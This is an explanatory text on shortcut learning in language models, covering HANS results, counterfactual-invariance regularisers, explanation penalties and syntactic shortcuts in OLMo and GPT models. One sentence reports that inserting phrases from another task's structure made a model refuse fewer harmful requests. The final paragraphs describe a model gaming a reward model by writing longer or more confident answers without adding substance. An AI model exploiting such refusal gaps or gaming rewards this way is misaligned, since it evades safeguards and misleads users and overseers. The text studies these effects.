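- **Lexical overlap:** The words of the hypothesis appear in the premise in any order, as in the example with the judge and the actor.
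- **Subsequence:** The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept".

The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. BERT had already been trained on a large amount of other text. The last three columns show accuracy on the HANS pairs where the premise does not imply the hypothesis, for which guessing would score 50%.

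| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, implied | Not implied, lexical overlap | Not implied, subsequence | Not implied, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models almost always predicted that the premise implied the hypothesis. People also find some of these sentences hard, but crowd workers were about equally accurate when the premise implied the hypothesis (75%) and when it did not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

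BERT probably failed because training on MultiNLI had not led it to use grammatical information that it could represent. Earlier research had found that it could tell the subject of a sentence from the object, yet it scored 0% on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT scored almost 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. The improvement partly carried over to comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", which HANS does not contain. Accuracy on misleading pairs of this kind rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

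BERT still fails the test after ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 84.6% accuracy on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs. The standard deviations were 0.2 and 9.8 points, so models that scored almost the same on MultiNLI differed widely on HANS, as D'Amour and colleagues' copies did on distorted photographs. The paper's method searches the training data for possible shortcuts, including combinations of features from both sentences, and then trains BERT to rely on them less. This raised accuracy on the misleading pairs to 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three runs. A simpler search for single telltale words reached 40.1% in one run.

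An explanation penalty would be hard to apply here. A model has to compare the overlapping words to get the right answer, so an annotator could not mark any of them as irrelevant.

### Does the text cause the label?

McCoy and colleagues could generate counterexamples from templates, but it is much harder to rewrite thousands of product reviews so that only one attribute changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, looked for a way to make a model ignore an attribute *Z*, such as a review's sentiment, without rewritten examples. Ideally, the model *f* would give the same output for a review *X* as for the version its author would have written if only *Z* had been different:

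$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Because nobody can observe both versions, the researchers derived conditions that such a model must meet on ordinary data, provided each example has a label for *Z*. Unlike invariant risk minimisation, this approach needs data from only one environment. But the right condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

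They compared two tasks based on Amazon reviews. In the first, BERT had to predict whether readers would vote a review helpful. The text causes this label, because people vote after reading. In the second, BERT had to predict whether the product was tagged "Clothing". Here the label causes the text, because people write about what they bought. In both tasks, *Z* was the reviewer's sentiment, measured by the star rating.

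The two conditions lead to two regularisers, which are extra training losses:

$$\text{marginal} = \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. The marginal regulariser compares the model's outputs for all negative reviews with its outputs for all positive ones. The conditional regulariser makes this comparison separately for each label.

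The clothing task shows why the marginal version can be wrong. In the training data, 70% of negative reviews and 30% of positive reviews had the "Clothing" tag. A perfect classifier would reproduce these percentages. Because they differ, its marginal loss would be large, although its conditional loss would be zero. To make them equal, a classifier would have to misclassify at least 20% of the reviews.

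With helpfulness votes, the problem reverses. Suppose that books get more positive reviews than other products and that book buyers vote more often. Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed, and the chances of a helpful vote are as follows:

| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 90% | 60% |
| Brief | 40% | 10% |

A model that uses only detail predicts "helpful" for half of the reviews of each sentiment, so its marginal loss is zero. But among the reviews that readers found helpful, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 69% of the positive ones are detailed, compared with 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 86% of the negative ones. The conditional loss is therefore above zero, even though the model does not use sentiment.

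This example assumes that a common cause, the type of product, links sentiment and votes. If the link came instead from how the reviews were selected for the dataset, the conditional regulariser could be the right one even though the text causes the label.

The experiments largely agreed with the theory. Veitch and colleagues tested each model on reviews in which they had swapped positive and negative adjectives, and on data with a different link between sentiment and label.

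| Task | Direction | Regulariser that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful votes | Text causes label | Marginal |
| "Clothing" tag | Label causes text | Conditional |
| MultiNLI | Label causes text | Conditional |

For the "Clothing" tag, the marginal regulariser made the model more sensitive to the swapped adjectives. In the helpfulness task, ordinary BERT did worse than guessing when the test data reversed the link between helpfulness and sentiment. A rule that calls negative reviews helpful would be right for 70% of the training data but only 20% of the test data with the strongest reversal.

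In MultiNLI, annotators wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so the label came before the text. The shortcut in this test was the link between negation words and contradictions. The conditional regulariser greatly improved worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy only slightly, but when the regulariser was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label.

A model can meet either condition and still react to changes in sentiment, because the conditions apply to whole distributions of outputs, not to individual reviews. In a test with an artificial shortcut attached to the words "the" and "a", changing the shortcut still flipped 1.4% of predictions with the conditional regulariser and 2.8% with the best marginal one. Ignoring *Z* completely can also discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed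 review. The extra detail results from the reviewer's sentiment, but it makes the review more helpful.

The conditional regulariser has the same limit as methods that reweight groups. If the training data had no positive clothing reviews, there would be nothing to compare with the negative ones.

### Training models on the words people marked

Explanation penalties require marks on words but no labels for *Z*. On text, researchers often apply them in the opposite direction from Ross and colleagues, using a loss that grows when a model's attributions differ from the words people marked as relevant. This approach is closer to the annotator rationales from which the method developed.

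In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) examined whether such penalties help under new conditions. They trained BigBird, a language model that can read long texts, to recognise the sentiment of short film reviews, then tested it on Amazon and Yelp reviews and on longer film reviews. For inference between sentences, they trained it on the e-SNLI dataset and tested it on MultiNLI. They tried 18 versions of the penalty, combining three ways to calculate attributions with six ways to measure their distance from the human marks.

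The table shows averages over three runs for ordinary training and three of the penalties. The attributions came from the attention weights in the model's last layer, from each word's input multiplied by its gradient, or from a separately trained extractor. The two inference columns give F1 averaged over the classes, and the others give accuracy.

| Training | Short film reviews | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI | MultiNLI |
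|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Trained extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

None of the 18 versions significantly improved results on the kind of data used in training, but on other datasets many did better and some did much worse. In the last row, accuracy is normal on the short film reviews but 15 points below ordinary training on the long ones. A developer with only the short reviews could not have told which versions would do better or worse on other data.

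The penalties also helped with contrast sets, which are test examples that people have edited to change their meaning. With the attention penalty in the table, a model classified both the original and every edited version correctly for 81.3% of film reviews, up from 73.9%. For inference, the figure rose only from 16.8% to 18.0%.

Joshi and colleagues also tried marking every word that appeared in a standard list of sentiment words, instead of having annotators read each review. With these marks, the input × gradient penalty reached 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews. This is about as good as with individual marks and takes much less work.

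The largest gain for sentiment is also one of the least certain. With ordinary training, accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over the three runs, so one bad run could account for much of the gain. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz ran a similar experiment 15 times for each method, with the same type of model and training task. They also tested whether the models relied more on the marked words.

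For this they used DecompX, an attribution method that tracks each word's contribution through the whole network and that they had not used in training. The two "agreement" columns below give the probability that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, and the other columns give F1. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. In the "strict" versions, the researchers forced the explanation loss close to its lowest possible value.

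| Training | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Agreement, last-layer attention | Agreement, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Attention | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Attention rollout | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Input × gradient | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Attention, strict | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Attention rollout, strict | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
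| Input × gradient, strict | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

In both studies, average results on new datasets were better with the attention penalty, but the size of the gain differed. On long film reviews, it was 6.3 points in ER-TEST and 2.1 points in the second study. For the input × gradient penalty, the gains were 5.7 and 0.1 points. Of the attention penalty's gains in the second study, only the one on Yelp was more than twice its standard error. Ferreira and colleagues noticed that the penalty mainly made very poor runs less common.

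They also disagree about the cause. The usual argument for these penalties is that models generalise better because they rely more on the words people mark as relevant. But the attention penalty raised agreement only for last-layer attention, which is the measure it trained. According to DecompX, the model relied on the marked words no more than before. This is possible because each word's representation already contains information from the other words by the last layer, so training can move that layer's attention to a marked word while earlier layers still mix in information from unmarked ones.

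The strict rollout penalty made the model rely more on the marked words, but the model's results fell by about two points on every new dataset. One possible reason is that the unmarked words are useful too, as Zaidan and colleagues had found with their film reviews.

This is good evidence against the usual explanation for the gains in sentiment analysis. It does not explain the larger gains from e-SNLI to MultiNLI, because Ferreira and colleagues did not test natural language inference. Neither experiment used training data with a known, planted shortcut, so they provide little evidence on whether a penalty can stop a model from using a word that someone has marked as irrelevant.

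### Does broader training remove the overlap shortcut?

Large language models are trained on far more text than BERT, and this broad training might remove a shortcut that smaller models rely on. Further training on narrow data might then introduce a new one.

Broader training seems to help on HANS, but not enough. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) describes an experiment that further trained LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI. On the HANS pairs where the premise does not imply the hypothesis, LLaMA scored 39.2% and Qwen 45.1%, compared with an average of 12% for BERT in 2019 and 50% for guessing. Adding general principles for the task, written in ordinary language, as a training signal raised the scores to 47.5% and 50.3% without much change on MultiNLI.

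The comparison with BERT is not entirely fair, because BERT had trained on all of MultiNLI and so had seen many more examples that support the shortcut. To separate the effects of broad and narrow training, researchers would need to compare each model's HANS score before and after training on MultiNLI.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from a model that received only a prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to reason step by step, judged inferences involving metaphors. Its accuracy tended to be lower when the two sentences shared fewer words and when they were longer. The paper suggests that high overlap may explain the strong results of large language models on such pairs. But pairs with little overlap may also be harder for other reasons. A stricter test would use pairs like those in HANS, where the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the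 second.

### New shortcuts from narrow training

McCoy and colleagues had already seen a repair create a new shortcut. In one experiment, their additional training pairs included passive premises that did not imply the hypothesis, but none that did. After this training, BERT got every pair wrong in which a passive premise did imply the hypothesis, though it had gotten them all right before. It had apparently learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis.

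In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models learn similar links between a sentence's grammar and its subject area. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure, defined by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then trained three sizes of OLMo-2-Instruct, an openly available language model, on 21,606 examples.

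At test time, the researchers replaced words in the prompts with their opposites, reworded the prompts using a different structure, or used the structure from a different subject area.

| Model size (parameters) | Structure from training | Same structure, opposite words | Reworded | Another subject's structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 75% | 51% |
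| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 84% | 40% |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, but using another subject's structure lowered it by 41 to 54 points. The largest model handled rewording best but had the largest drop when the structure came from another subject.

These results show that the models learned the link, but they are weaker evidence that sentence structure overrode meaning. The researchers deliberately kept the wording neutral, so a prompt might contain only the statement that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something. That wording doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a country or some other fact. The dataset had about two examples for each person, place or thing, so the structure may often have been the only clue to the right kind of answer, and a model that used it would then have been following the best evidence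 available.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in existing models, using prompts from FlanV2, a collection of tasks for training models to follow instructions. For each task, they sorted prompt structures by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording. They then replaced some words with synonyms and measured accuracy again. The table gives the results for judging the sentiment of tweets and for e-SNLI.

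| Model | Tweets, structures it had answered correctly | Tweets, other structures | e-SNLI, structures it had answered correctly | e-SNLI, other structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

Three of the four models did much worse on the other structures, but the sorting itself could produce a gap. If a model finds some prompts harder than others for any reason, it will tend to fail on them again after a few words change. Some of the samples also look small. On the tweets, GPT-4o-mini's four scores for structures it had answered correctly are all multiples of one eighth, as they would be with eight test prompts.

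The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether these models were trained on FlanV2. They confirmed that training only for OLMo-2-7B, and they tested no reasoning models. They also found that adding phrases with a structure from another kind of task could make OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refuse fewer harmful requests.

Reward models could pick up shortcuts in a similar way. Developers use them to train language models to give answers that people prefer. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, each labeled with the one a person chose. Suppose the longer answer won 70% of the comparisons because it usually contained more useful detail. A reward model that measured only length would correctly predict about 70% of new comparisons of the same kind. But a language model trained to earn high rewards could learn to write longer answers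 without adding detail, and length would no longer indicate quality. A reward model that favored a certain style, such as a confident tone, could fail in the same way.

In these cases, the shift would come from using the reward model, not from a change of hospital or camera. Veitch and colleagues' analysis also suggests that it could be difficult to correct. People choose an answer after reading it, so the text causes the label, as it does with helpfulness votes. A marginal regulariser could make the reward model ignore length, but it might also stop the model from rewarding useful detail, because detailed answers tend to be longer.
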